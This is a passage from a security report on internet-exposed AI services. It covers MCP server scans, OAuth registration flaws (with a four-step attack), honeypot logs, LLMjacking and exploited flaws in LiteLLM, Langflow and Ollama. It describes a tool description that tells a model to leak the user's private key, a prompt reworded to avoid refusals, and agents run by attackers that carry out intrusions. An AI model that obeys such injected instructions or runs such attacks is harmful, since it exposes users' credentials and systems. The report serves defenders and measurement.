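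The scans also differ on which version of MCP the servers use. Censys recorded the March 2025 version on 89% of services, while Wiz found nearly all on the original version. This is probably because of the handshake, in which the client proposes a version and the server normally accepts it if it supports it. Each team may therefore mostly have recorded the version its own scanner proposed. If so, Wiz's result is weak evidence that owners run software too old to support a login.

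### What the tool lists advertise

Censys sorted the services by matching their tool names against a large set of text patterns. It found 1,056 that advertised direct access to databases, about 8% of the total, and many offered to run any query the caller wrote. Another 687 advertised control of the machine itself. About 90 of these had tools named "run command" or something similar, and some offered screenshots, mouse control and keyboard input on Windows. One appeared to run on someone's laptop and offered a command line and clipboard access. Censys also found 145 services that handled email and other notifications, and 9 that processed payments.

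Sorting by name left about half or more of the 11,379 services that offered tools outside the nine main categories. Those categories add up to 5,700 services, and Censys counted some of them more than once. The services left out could include one whose tool queries a payroll database but has an uninformative name.

The totals aren't a count of separate owners either. About 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service, including 319 copies of a "Civic Agent Network" that differed mainly in the local area each was named after.

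*MCP Security*, by the security company TrendAI, reports 492 servers with neither a login nor encryption and 1,402 tools among them, and states that over 90% gave direct read access to a data source. But a tool that looks up the weather also reads from a data source, so the percentage doesn't show how much of the data was private. At least eight of the servers had tools to create, change and delete cloud resources. A stranger who could use those tools would control part of the owner's cloud account.

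### What an advertised tool proves

When a scan finds that a server lists a tool to anonymous callers, that does not prove they can use it. The server may require a login for calls but not for the list, which Wiz considers a reasonable design, or the tool may need a personal token that the caller must supply. Even a tool that anyone can call may be of little use to an attacker. It could belong to an unfinished test with no database behind it, or run commands inside a container that holds nothing of value.

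Some of the servers are probably decoys. Censys found one, described as a company's production server, on 18 hosts. It had database settings and what looked like API keys, but none of the data seemed genuine. Another server offered a tool for adding two numbers, but its description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login key and include it in the request. Censys thought this server was a demonstration, but it shows that whoever writes a tool list can also attack the agents that read it.

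Censys didn't call any tools, so it couldn't tell how many worked. Wiz called some and found that about 42% of the exposed servers in its survey returned real data and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. If all of these were among the 70% that listed their tools, then about 60% of the servers that listed tools returned real data and about one in seven exposed a sensitive system. Wiz surveyed companies' cloud environments, however, so these rates may be too high for the servers Censys found, which seem to include many hobby projects and tests.

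Zhou and colleagues also tried some randomly chosen open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, a company's internal customer database, let any caller query more than 5,000 records of names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't state how many servers they tried, so we can't calculate how common such exposures are. Their experience suggests that most of the danger comes from a small number of servers that hold something valuable.

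### Why servers with a login can still be weak

OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Suppose an agent on a laptop needs to use a tool server that manages the user's documents. The agent's client opens a login page in the browser, where the user logs in and approves the request. The login service redirects the browser to the client's callback address with a short-lived code. The client exchanges this code for a token, which it sends with later requests. An attacker who controls the callback address can receive the code and may be able to obtain the token.

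Normally a developer registers the client and its callback address in advance and receives a client ID. This is impractical for MCP, where many clients connect to servers that the clients' developers have never heard of. Dynamic client registration lets a client register itself by sending a callback address to the login service, which immediately returns an ID.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that offered dynamic registration, a different group from the 119 in Knostic's sample, which had no login. On 114 of the 119, an anonymous caller could register any callback address. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

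1. The attacker registers a client with a callback address on a website they control and receives a genuine client ID.
2. They use the ID to make a login link, which leads to the real login service, and persuade a victim to open it.
3. The victim logs in, sees a request for access and approves it.
4. The login service redirects the victim's browser to the attacker's website with the code, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token.

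The attacker can then impersonate the victim on the tool server. Unlike an attack on an open server, this one requires the victim to click a link and approve access.

Twelve servers had a second registration flaw: they accepted client IDs that nobody had registered. At least one of the two flaws was present on 115 servers, which is the 96.6% that Zhou and colleagues report.

OAuth's PKCE safeguard ties each code to the client that began the login. The researchers could omit or weaken it on 81 servers. PKCE protects against someone who intercepts another client's code, but it can't stop the attack above, because the attacker's own client began the login. The victim's best chance to notice the attack is on the approval page, but 72 servers did not show the callback address there.

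Another weakness arises when a tool server logs in to an outside service on the user's behalf, as 81 of the 119 do. This adds a second OAuth exchange inside the first. During the second exchange, seven servers sent the first exchange's return address through the user's browser and did not check whether it had been altered. An attacker could replace the address with their own and receive the victim's authorization code.

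The 96.6% applies only to the 119 servers that the researchers could test, not to MCP logins in general. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, 1,118 advertised dynamic registration, and the researchers then removed duplicates, broken servers and others that didn't allow a complete login. They excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, and these may well be better protected. The rate is also high partly because dynamic registration exists to accept clients that the login service doesn't know. Even so, seven of the nine CVEs from the study concern unrestricted callback addresses, including one in a service that monitors application errors.

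Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in every server they tested and report 325 in total. Their counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, and they don't explain the difference. They confirmed the flaws by hand with their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

MCP's developers have since moved away from dynamic registration. In the replacement, a client's ID is the web address of a document that lists its callback addresses, so an attacker can't add an address to another developer's client. An attacker could still publish a document for their own client, so users would still have to read the approval page. Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps the old method for backward compatibility, but the developers plan to remove it in a later version.

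### How many OpenClaw control panels are exposed

Among agent control panels, researchers have counted OpenClaw's most often, and published totals range from about 21,000 to 500,000.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week before. Censys identified them by page titles containing either of the software's two earlier names, so it would have missed any copy whose title already said OpenClaw. Most of the copies were reachable but required a token to use them. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered a separate report from the security rating firm SecurityScorecard, which also put the number in the tens of thousands. Sabin reports that Censys had counted more than 54,000 panels by July. These figures are consistent with fast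 growth in January and slower growth afterwards, although the search terms may also have changed.

The figure of 500,000 is much harder to reconcile with the others. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent software, takes it from public reporting in late March and gives no scanning method. The figure covers OpenClaw alone, yet it is almost twice the total of about 268,000 addresses that Censys found for all 44 AI products in July. If the March and July figures for OpenClaw were both accurate, about nine in ten exposed panels would have disappeared in four months.

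The larger figure might be a cumulative total, or it might count one machine several times under different hostnames and ports. It might also include copies that address scans can't detect. Censys notes that many owners reportedly reach their agents through Cloudflare tunnels, which keep the machine off the public internet. Tunnels could make the Censys figure too low, but nobody has published a count of agents reached this way, and there is no evidence that tunnels hide more than 400,000 panels.

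Li and colleagues also cite more than 30,000 copies with material security risks and more than 15,000 that attackers could take over through known flaws. Both numbers would fit a total in the tens of thousands. The July count of 54,000 is the better figure to use because its source and date are known.

### Flaws in OpenClaw by component

A token protects a control panel only if the software checks it correctly, and researchers have found many errors in OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the component each affected.

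| Component | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes requests between the other parts | 121 |
| Message channels | Receive messages from Telegram, Slack and similar platforms | 119 |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run on the host | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the tool calls that the model requests | 69 |
| Container boundary | Confines the agent's tools to a container | 39 |
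| Plugins and skills | Add functions and instructions from other developers | 28 |
| Context window | Holds everything the model reads during a session | 11 |
| Other | Host system, model provider and links between agents | 6 |

The gateway, the part that an internet scan finds, has the most advisories and the most serious ones, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Li and colleagues describe one critical flaw in which the gateway accepted a caller's claim to be an administrator without checking it. A scan would have recorded a panel with this flaw as protected by a token.

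The message channels have nearly as many advisories, and an attacker can reach them without finding the panel. OpenClaw is supposed to accept messages only from approved senders, but many of its 15 channel adapters identified senders by details that people can change on the messaging platform. Anyone who copied an approved sender's details could send instructions to the agent. Owners who take their panel off the internet are still exposed to this attack while the agent reads messages from outside.

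A website can also reach a panel that listens only on the loopback address and so does not appear in internet scans. Li and colleagues describe a flaw that let a malicious page connect through the visitor's browser to the gateway, which trusted local connections too readily.

Most of the 77 command-policy advisories arose because OpenClaw checked the text of each command against a list of approved commands. The same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding new ones that the check missed. Suwansathit and colleagues also show that three gateway and host flaws, none rated critical, can be combined to run code on the host without logging in. Severity ratings for single flaws can therefore understate the risk to a whole installation.

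Only 11 advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection takes effect. The low count doesn't make prompt injection a minor problem for OpenClaw, because an advisory usually describes a specific error that a developer can fix, and the tendency of models to follow instructions in outside text has no such fix. The counts also depend on where researchers looked. In February, the command policy had the most of the 190 advisories, but the gateway overtook it as the total grew. Li and colleagues give a much lower total, just over 100 by April, because they rely on public trackers with different rules for what to include.

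### Workflow tools and AI hacking tools

The workflow tool n8n had the most exposed copies of any product in the July Censys data. Sabin reports nearly 114,000 copies, and about 77,000 of them (two thirds) ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical flaw. Running an affected version doesn't by itself mean that an attacker could take over a copy. Even a copy with no connection to a model can be a valuable target, because workflow tools often store credentials for the services they connect.

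The newest count, reported on 30 November in *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026), found about 4,200 exposed instances of AI hacking tools, which people use to carry out attacks or test defences. The count comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet and warns network owners about what it finds. In April, Censys had classified 31 MCP servers as offensive security tools, some with programs for guessing passwords and exploiting known flaws.

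If an exposed hacking tool belongs to a company's own security testers and lacks a login, strangers may be able to launch attacks from the company's address and read its test results. If nobody at the company recognises the tool, an intruder may have installed it. A scan can't distinguish between these cases, but the network's owner can start by asking its security team.

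## What decoy servers record attackers doing

Scans show which AI services outsiders can reach, but much of the public evidence of what outsiders do with them comes from honeypots, which are decoy services that researchers run to record requests. A decoy has no ordinary customers, so everyone in its logs either searched for it or found it while scanning. However, search engines and researchers scan the same addresses as attackers, and their requests can look identical to an attacker's.

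### How a decoy AI service works

A honeypot has to look real long enough for a caller to reveal what they want. Researchers classify honeypots by how much a caller can do. A low-interaction honeypot returns fixed replies in the right format. A medium-interaction honeypot tracks what each caller has done and changes its replies to match. A high-interaction honeypot gives callers a working system to break into. This reveals the most, but an intruder could use the system to attack someone else.

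*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes two imitation Ollama servers built at the Technical University of Denmark, one low-interaction and one medium-interaction. Neither contains a language model. The low-interaction version always lists the same models and gives a fixed reply to any prompt. The medium-interaction version keeps a separate model list for each caller and adds any model the caller appears to download. It can also do simple sums, repeat a phrase on request and return stored answers to common prompts.

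Attackers could recognize either version as a decoy by its speed, because a simple program replies much faster than a model. The researchers timed a real Ollama server and added similar delays. Switching to a model that isn't in memory takes more than 50 seconds, and a simulated download of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight and a half minutes.

Even a decoy without a model can record how an attacker's agent is built. An agent's software usually sends its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every request, because the model server keeps no memory between requests. Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI security company, points out that whoever runs the server can therefore read the agent's whole design in a single request.

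### What four decoys recorded in 84 days

Elzer and colleagues put one decoy of each version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and one of each on their university's network. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. The table groups the requests in the order a caller would normally make them.

| Stage | What the caller requests | Requests | Share |
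|---|---|---|---|
| Find the service | Front page or version number | 46,212 | 15.9% |
| List its models | Installed or running models and their details | 184,629 | 63.5% |
| Test or use a model | Text, chat or embeddings | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Change models or probe the host | Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The first two rows, which cover requests only for information about the service or its models, make up 79.36% of all requests. Few callers went through every stage. The median address sent two or three requests to a decoy, while one address sent 63,690 to a single decoy, 22% of all requests in the study.

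Only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses requested the front page, where someone who doesn't know what a machine runs would normally start. The people using the other addresses may have found the decoys through a search engine such as Shodan, or first visited from a different address.

Most of the 55,835 text and chat prompts that callers sent were easy ways to check that a model was really answering. Arithmetic, such as 7 times 8, made up 31,703 (57%) of all prompts. Callers also told the model to repeat something (5,687 prompts), greeted it (2,988) and asked it to reverse a string of random characters (1,536). In another 4,148 prompts, they asked about the model or the machine, including its instructions, hostnames and passwords.

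In far fewer prompts, callers seem to be using the model for real work. They sent 2,008 general-knowledge or creative-writing prompts and 51 about code. Some callers also supplied tools for reading and writing files, apparently to test whether the model could run an agent.

Callers asked for harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs, in only 19 prompts. That is a poor measure of how many callers wanted such content, because the decoys could not write anything useful. A caller who planned to produce phishing emails would probably have sent a test first and left when the answer was wrong. Callers also made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

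More than half of the 3,983 attempts to modify models appear to have been tests. Downloads account for 3,832 of the attempts and came from only 45 addresses. In 2,232 of the downloads, the caller used a name that looked like a test, often that of a model that doesn't exist. Such a request can reveal, without changing anything, whether a server accepts changes from strangers.

The 121 requests to create a model were more varied. In 29, the caller reused the name of an official model, which could lead the owner to run an altered copy. Another 27 inserted a message asking for a Bitcoin donation, and some contained scripts to install cryptocurrency mining software. Five set up a persona called Drakonchik, with instructions to recruit students to a "sovereign AI" organisation.

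*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes callers who tried to replace the model behind a decoy server. If this had worked on a real server, they could have altered the tool calls it returned to developers and used them to attack the developers' computers.

**Probing the host.** Some callers used the model functions to try to reach the host machine. In 55 download requests, they replaced the model name with a path to a file, such as one containing cloud credentials or private login keys. Ten gave internal network addresses, an attempt at server-side request forgery. In another 31 download and upload requests, callers gave outside addresses, mostly those of callback services, which record whether a server has connected to them.

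One series of requests from a Russian internet provider combined most of these methods. It looks more like an automated test than the exploitation campaign Elzer and colleagues describe. The caller labelled the requests with CVE numbers, some of them nonexistent or unrelated, and told the model to send user data to a web address reserved for examples, where nobody could have collected it.

### How the totals compare with other decoys

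| Source | Decoys | Period | Recorded | Average per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 4 | 84 days | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | 866 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 site imitating 5 services | 20 days | 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses | 834 |
| Lenhard | 14 | 4 weeks | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses | About 1,090 |
| Kaspersky | 1 | 1 month | Over 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at AI | About 870 aimed at AI |

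HIVE-AI is a decoy system by Yáñez and Tobón (2026), who focused on analysing the logs with a language model and protecting that model from prompt injection in the recorded requests. The figures come from the summary by Elzer and colleagues.

Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes the experiment in the last row, which someone else ran. A researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, look like a powerful AI server with several products installed. It held 500 saved answers from a real model, and a script chose the closest one for each prompt. It also advertised a tool server with a function for retrieving credentials.

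The daily averages are close partly by chance. The four Danish decoys individually averaged between 244 and 1,859 requests a day, and a single busy caller can change an average a great deal. It is safer to conclude that an open AI server is likely to receive hundreds of unsolicited requests a day, most of them harmless on their own.

Lenhard's decoys, which imitated LiteLLM and vLLM as well as Ollama, recorded much the same mix of requests as the Danish ones. Requests for model lists, versions and status made up 76.5% of the total. Only about 6% of addresses asked a model to generate anything, and 0.7% of requests were attempts to tamper with models or administrative functions. Another 13.9% of requests had little to do with AI. Their senders were looking for accidentally published password files or trying exploits against unrelated products such as WordPress, which is background traffic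 that any web server receives.

Visitors to the Raspberry Pi decoy were more interested in using the model. In the last week, they made 175 attempts to hijack it. One wanted help with a microprocessor's technical documentation, another wanted an erotic novel, and a third tried to reach Anthropic's models through it. The researcher saw no attempts to run code on the machine. Kaspersky's editors found this surprising and suggested that the logging may have had gaps, which is reasonable because other decoys recorded such attempts.

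Decoys run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recorded about 689,000 attempts against AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. A few persistent callers could account for much of the ninefold increase in attempts, as they did in Denmark. The shorter delay is better evidence of wider scanning, because it doesn't depend on how often each caller repeats a request.

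A new server may receive no malicious requests for its first few hours. Lenhard writes that scanners will find an open model server within minutes, but his own decoys took up to five hours to receive their first malicious request. Shodan found the Raspberry Pi within three hours, and requests that looked like reconnaissance began an hour later.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Many of the requests in these logs could have come from researchers' scans. Cisco's scan asked an arithmetic question and Intruder's sent "Hello", and a decoy would have recorded both.

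Elzer and colleagues classify requests by what they would do. They count file paths, mining scripts and attempts to reach internal addresses as attacks, but they don't automatically treat requests for information as malicious, since Shodan and Censys make them too. This is a sensible way to describe behaviour, but it doesn't establish intent, because researchers also send requests that would exploit a flaw.

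GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* relies more on who appears to be sending the requests. GreyNoise, which sells data on internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two campaigns in them.

In one campaign, callers tried to make the decoys connect to callback services. They used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same network fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool. GreyNoise concluded that the callers were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws, because callbacks are a standard research technique. It had some doubts about their ethics because of the campaign's scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions over 48 hours at Christmas.

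The other campaign came from two addresses, which produced 80,469 sessions in 11 days, 88% of the total. The caller tried more than 73 models with harmless questions, such as how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to find model proxies that would give strangers access to paid commercial models. It attributed the campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of exploiting other software, involving more than 200 vulnerabilities.

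GreyNoise considered the campaign with the less intrusive requests more dangerous. It concluded that the sender was building a target list, which is plausible but unproven. The addresses' history supports this conclusion, but hosting companies reassign servers to new customers, and GreyNoise reports no theft after the requests.

Pillar Security, an AI security company, looked for links between the callers and a business. It recorded about 35,000 sessions, an average of 972 a day, in a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three linked parties: one scanned for open servers, another checked that they worked, and a third resold access to them. The evidence for the links included domain-name servers and email settings shared by two websites, and a hosting company with thousands of abuse complaints.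 Shared domain-name servers are weak evidence, since one provider can assign the same ones to many customers. But a website that sells the access is much clearer evidence of motive than a list of test questions.

Pillar attributed a separate campaign, against tool servers, to a different party with different aims. That campaign made up 60% of attack traffic by the end of January. A reseller has little use for a company's database tool, but an intruder might use one to steal customer records or reach other systems.

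### From stolen keys to resold access

LLMjacking began with stolen cloud accounts. In May 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen credentials to run paid models at the victim's expense, and named the practice. They estimated a worst-case bill of $46,000 a day, which was a projection rather than a victim's actual bill (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*).

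By 2025, thieves were selling access through reverse proxies. The buyer sends a prompt to the proxy, which attaches a stolen key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. The buyer never sees the key, so the seller can replace it when the owner cancels it. Clark reports that such proxies handled billions of stolen tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge for use. Lenhard describes a similar "relay market" whose sellers use stolen keys, and accounts they register in bulk, to resell access to American models at a steep discount.

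Open model servers gave these sellers another source of model access. Attackers don't need to steal a key to use one, and no provider can close their account. They can use only as much computing power as the server has, whereas with a stolen key they can keep adding to the owner's bill until the owner notices or a spending limit stops them. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* covered a warning from Google about stolen keys and proxy services, and put possible bills at $100,000 within minutes.

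The Danish logs contain a possible sign of resale. In 172 requests, the caller told the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models. A reseller could do this to pass off a free model as an expensive one, but Elzer and colleagues don't link the requests to any seller.

### Hijacked models that drive attack tools

An attack tool built around a language model may call the model hundreds of times while it examines a target. Using a model on someone else's server saves the attacker money and hides who they are. Several teams recorded attackers doing this in 2026.

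Zenity Labs describes three cases recorded by its Ollama and LiteLLM decoys between March and May. In the most serious, a caller sent an Ollama decoy a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an agent that tests systems for security flaws without human help. The caller told the decoy to attack a French auction website and then repeatedly told it to retry, which suggests a person was watching. Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt.

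The other two cases stopped at preparation. One caller connected HexStrike AI, a collection of 150 hacking tools, but named no target. Another connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key. The second caller's instructions described a login bypass as a "control-flow alteration", apparently to avoid refusals, but the only messages they sent were tests such as "hello". Zenity confirmed that the software was Codex by running its own copy and comparing the requests. The caller's requests also included the name of a GitHub account that was probably theirs.

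On 12 June, Clark's team at Sysdig saw someone use an open Ollama server to develop an attack tool, and recorded its instructions for about eight and a half hours. The tool worked in stages:

1. It identified the software on a target and matched the version to known vulnerabilities.
2. The model proposed ways to exploit them, and a separate program checked whether any had worked.
3. Once the tool had access, the model searched the files it obtained for passwords and other secrets. This was the most frequent task, with well over a hundred requests.
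4. The model then chose the next step towards fuller control of the machine.

The developer added stages and rewrote others during the day, then returned with the enlarged tool on 14 June. They had also told the model to treat text from a target as data and never as instructions, to guard against prompt injection.

Every target was on a private network. Some were practice applications the developer had apparently set up, and others were consistent with a well-known training site for hackers. Clark calls the developer a threat actor but concedes that the tool might have a legitimate purpose. Using the server without permission was improper either way, but this case does not show an attack on a real victim.

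On 21 October 2026, Symantec's Threat Hunter Team published a report on a malicious agent that mines cryptocurrency. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says the agent recruits other agents to do the mining, but *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) gives a more precise account. The agent searches for open model servers, proxies and tool servers, and uses the models it finds to plan its attacks. Its own modules then scan other machines, break into them and install mining software. The word "rogue" in the first title is misleading, because people built the agent to do this.

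In the summer of 2026, Symantec used a decoy to capture attackers' instructions to an AI agent. The instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy did not run the tools, so the capture shows what the operators designed the agent to do but not how well it worked. Symantec found no new techniques in the instructions, and thought the main change was that less skilled attackers could now run a broad campaign by giving the model a goal.

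Decoy logs still rarely show anyone using the servers to launch attacks on third parties. Elzer and colleagues recorded no such cases, but their decoys had no model, so an attack tool would have received useless replies and failed at its first step.

One AWS decoy posed as a tool server with functions that appeared to return cloud credentials and run commands. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that within ten seconds of requesting the list of tools, a visitor had tested the decoy credentials and opened a second connection. It went on to take 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including listing storage and user accounts and setting up scheduled jobs to keep its access. It also tried to obtain a key for Amazon's paid model service, as an LLMjacker would.

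AWS concluded that the visitor was an AI agent with almost no human help. Its speed and lack of typing errors rule out a person at a keyboard but not an ordinary script. The visitor also tried five ways of moving the test data, changing method whenever one failed. This is better evidence of an AI agent, because a script can switch only to alternatives its author has prepared.

### What decoys miss

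Decoys mostly attract people who will use any open server they find. Someone who wants a particular company's records starts with that company's websites, staff and suppliers, and has no reason to visit an unadvertised server unconnected to it. Decoys therefore provide little evidence about targeted intrusions. They also rarely imitate a real business's website chatbot, through which an attacker might get into a customer's account or obtain a refund.

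Skilled callers may recognise a decoy and leave. By the third week of the Raspberry Pi experiment, one scanning tool had begun sending simple abstract questions to distinguish a live model from saved answers. Lenhard's visitors used a riddle about a farmer's sheep and changed the numbers each time, so a saved answer would usually be wrong. Callers who avoid decoys this way are likely to be the more careful ones, so decoy records make attackers as a whole look cruder than they are.

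An unconvincing decoy can also record more requests than a convincing one. In the Danish study, the low-interaction decoys received 203,303 requests and the medium-interaction ones 87,584, although nearly the same number of addresses visited each kind. Elzer and colleagues attribute the difference to automated retries and probing. A large total may therefore reflect software repeating requests after failing to get a suitable response.

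Most of the other reports come from companies that sell security products, and word choice can make similar traffic sound more or less threatening. GreyNoise counts all 91,403 of its sessions as attacks, including those it thinks came from researchers and the thousands in which the caller only wrote "hi". The Danish team calls the requests it received "interactions" and has published its data and software, so others can check how it sorted them. The instructions the companies captured are more convincing than their totals, because a 140,000-character plan to attack a named website needs little interpretation. Decoys cannot measure the share of real servers on which such a plan has succeeded.

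## Exploited software flaws and breach statistics

A login protects an AI service only if the software enforces it, and a flaw can expose data and systems that the owner never meant to make accessible. In the first half of 2026, serious flaws were disclosed in four products: LiteLLM, the model proxy; Langflow, a visual tool for building agents; Ollama; and LMDeploy, a less common model server from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Programmers have known about these kinds of flaws for decades. The evidence that attackers used them varies by flaw, from full break-ins on decoy systems to no known use.

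### LiteLLM: a faulty login check in front of every key

The LiteLLM proxy looks up each caller's key in its database. From version 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, it pasted the key into the text of the database query. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker could therefore send database commands in place of a key and read the database, an attack known as SQL injection. The attacker didn't need a valid key because the injection happened during the login check.

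Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, identifies three tables an attacker would want: those holding the proxy's virtual keys, the credentials for the model providers, and the server's settings, which typically include the master key. LiteLLM doesn't tie a key to a network address by default, so a stolen key works from anywhere. A single successful attack could give an attacker every provider account behind the proxy, which Clark compares to the takeover of a cloud account. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, are more cautious in *Security Update*. They write that the practical impact depends on the proxy's configuration, the database's permissions and the data stored there.

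Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw with a parameterised query. Dholakia and Jaffer released the fix before they published the advisory, so owners who updated promptly had it before most attackers knew where the flaw was.

Clark's team at Sysdig recorded the first attempt on 26 April. The attacker immediately targeted the three tables that contain secrets and ignored those that list users and teams. When one table name returned nothing in lower case, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's capitalisation. Clark infers that the attacker had read the database's design or had help from a language model, either of which would have been easy because LiteLLM's code is public. After 29 variations, the last request was a crude attempt to return any row, which suggests a program working through a prepared list.

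The attempt apparently achieved nothing. Clark did not see anyone use a stolen key, create a new one or log in to a provider's account. According to NVD, CISA still added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 8 May and gave federal agencies until 11 May to deal with it.

Clark and LiteLLM's managers also differ on what owners should do afterwards. Dholakia and Jaffer suggest searching the database's query history if strangers could reach the proxy while it ran an affected version. Clark would replace every key the proxy held, even without evidence of theft. Clark's advice is safer, because PostgreSQL, the database LiteLLM uses, doesn't keep a full record of queries by default.

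### Langflow: twelve exploited flaws in one product

Langflow's most heavily exploited flaw in 2026 was CVE-2026-33017. Before version 1.9.0, a function for building public workflows accepted data containing Python code and ran that code on the server without sandboxing it (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). The function required no login. An attacker who can run code this way controls the program, its files and its database. Workflows often contain keys for model providers, cloud accounts and other databases.

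Exploiting CVE-2026-55255 did require a login. Langflow let callers run a workflow by giving its ID, without checking that the workflow was theirs. The shop assistant's order lookup has the same flaw if it accepts any order number from anyone. Langflow's IDs are long random strings that nobody could guess, so an attacker must first find somewhere the software reveals them. Langflow 1.9.1 added the missing check.

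*Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes one attacker who used both flaws on 25 June. They first checked whether the server logged visitors in automatically, a setting that makes the login requirement almost meaningless. They then requested a list of workflows and, 20 seconds later, tried to run the listed workflows with the instruction "leak api keys". After two such requests, they used the other flaw in about four waves of attacks, trying to install a program from their own server. The program never arrived, and the attacker's script kept retrying without detecting the failure.

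Clark calls this choice a paradox because the neglected flaw had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 and the popular one 9.3. But Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity list the neglected flaw at 8.4 in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*. Its two scores probably come from different versions of the scoring system, and at 8.4 there is no paradox. Clark's practical explanation holds with either score. On a server with a single owner, the popular flaw gives an attacker everything the neglected one does, with less work because it needs no login. The neglected flaw, which involves workflow ownership, matters more on a hosted service. The provider may confine each customer's code, but an attacker could still run another customer's workflow with that customer's credentials.

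VulnCheck, the company Reiter and colleagues work for, keeps its own list of exploited flaws. The list contained one Langflow flaw before 2026 and twelve by 11 August. CISA's catalogue included four of them by 7 July and six by 4 August.

| Langflow flaw | Listed by VulnCheck | Listed by CISA | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 days |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 days |
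| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 days |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 days |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | None |

A company that patched only the flaws CISA listed would have left one of these open for about four months, and another for about five, after VulnCheck recorded attacks. A listing also doesn't indicate how much damage a flaw has done. NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* cites Clark's article, which describes only two requests exploiting that flaw, both from the same attacker.

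Estimates of the number of potential victims differ widely. Clark writes that about 7,000 servers were under attack through CVE-2026-33017 but gives no source for the figure. Reiter and colleagues later found only hundreds of Langflow servers online and vulnerable, and Marr's hostname search found just over 300 installations of any version. Owners may have patched or disconnected many servers in the meantime, but the larger figure is poorly supported.

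VulnCheck also ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three of the flaws. The attacks repeatedly hit VulnCheck's own machines, so the count doesn't measure the number of victims. Using real copies also lets researchers see what an intruder does after getting in.

Eight days after a copy went online, one attacker opened a command line on it through a flaw that let them write files anywhere on the machine. They installed remote-control software, scheduled a script to run every hour, and ran a program that gathered credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. On 8 June, 19 days after the break-in, VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited.

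An intruder first broke into another decoy on 22 April, through a flaw that CISA had listed almost a year earlier. A cryptocurrency miner followed on 29 May. On 10 June someone turned off the machine's audit log, and two weeks later the intruder was using the machine to scan for other targets and had connected to another computer. Reiter and colleagues attribute all this activity to one attacker. They may be right, but 27 days passed between the first break-in and the next activity, and several intruders can occupy the same unpatched machine.

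### Ollama: other people's conversations in a model file

The flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, let a stranger copy part of the server's memory. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), from Cyera, the data security company that discovered the flaw, describes an attack that takes three requests and no login. A model file begins with a description of its contents, including how many numbers each part holds. The attack works because Ollama did not check that description before version 0.17.1.

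1. The attacker uploads a file that contains far fewer numbers than its description promises.
2. They ask the server to convert the file to another numerical format. The server reads past the end of the real data into whatever lies next to it in memory, and writes everything into a new model.
3. They tell the server to upload the new model to a computer they control, and extract the stolen memory from it.

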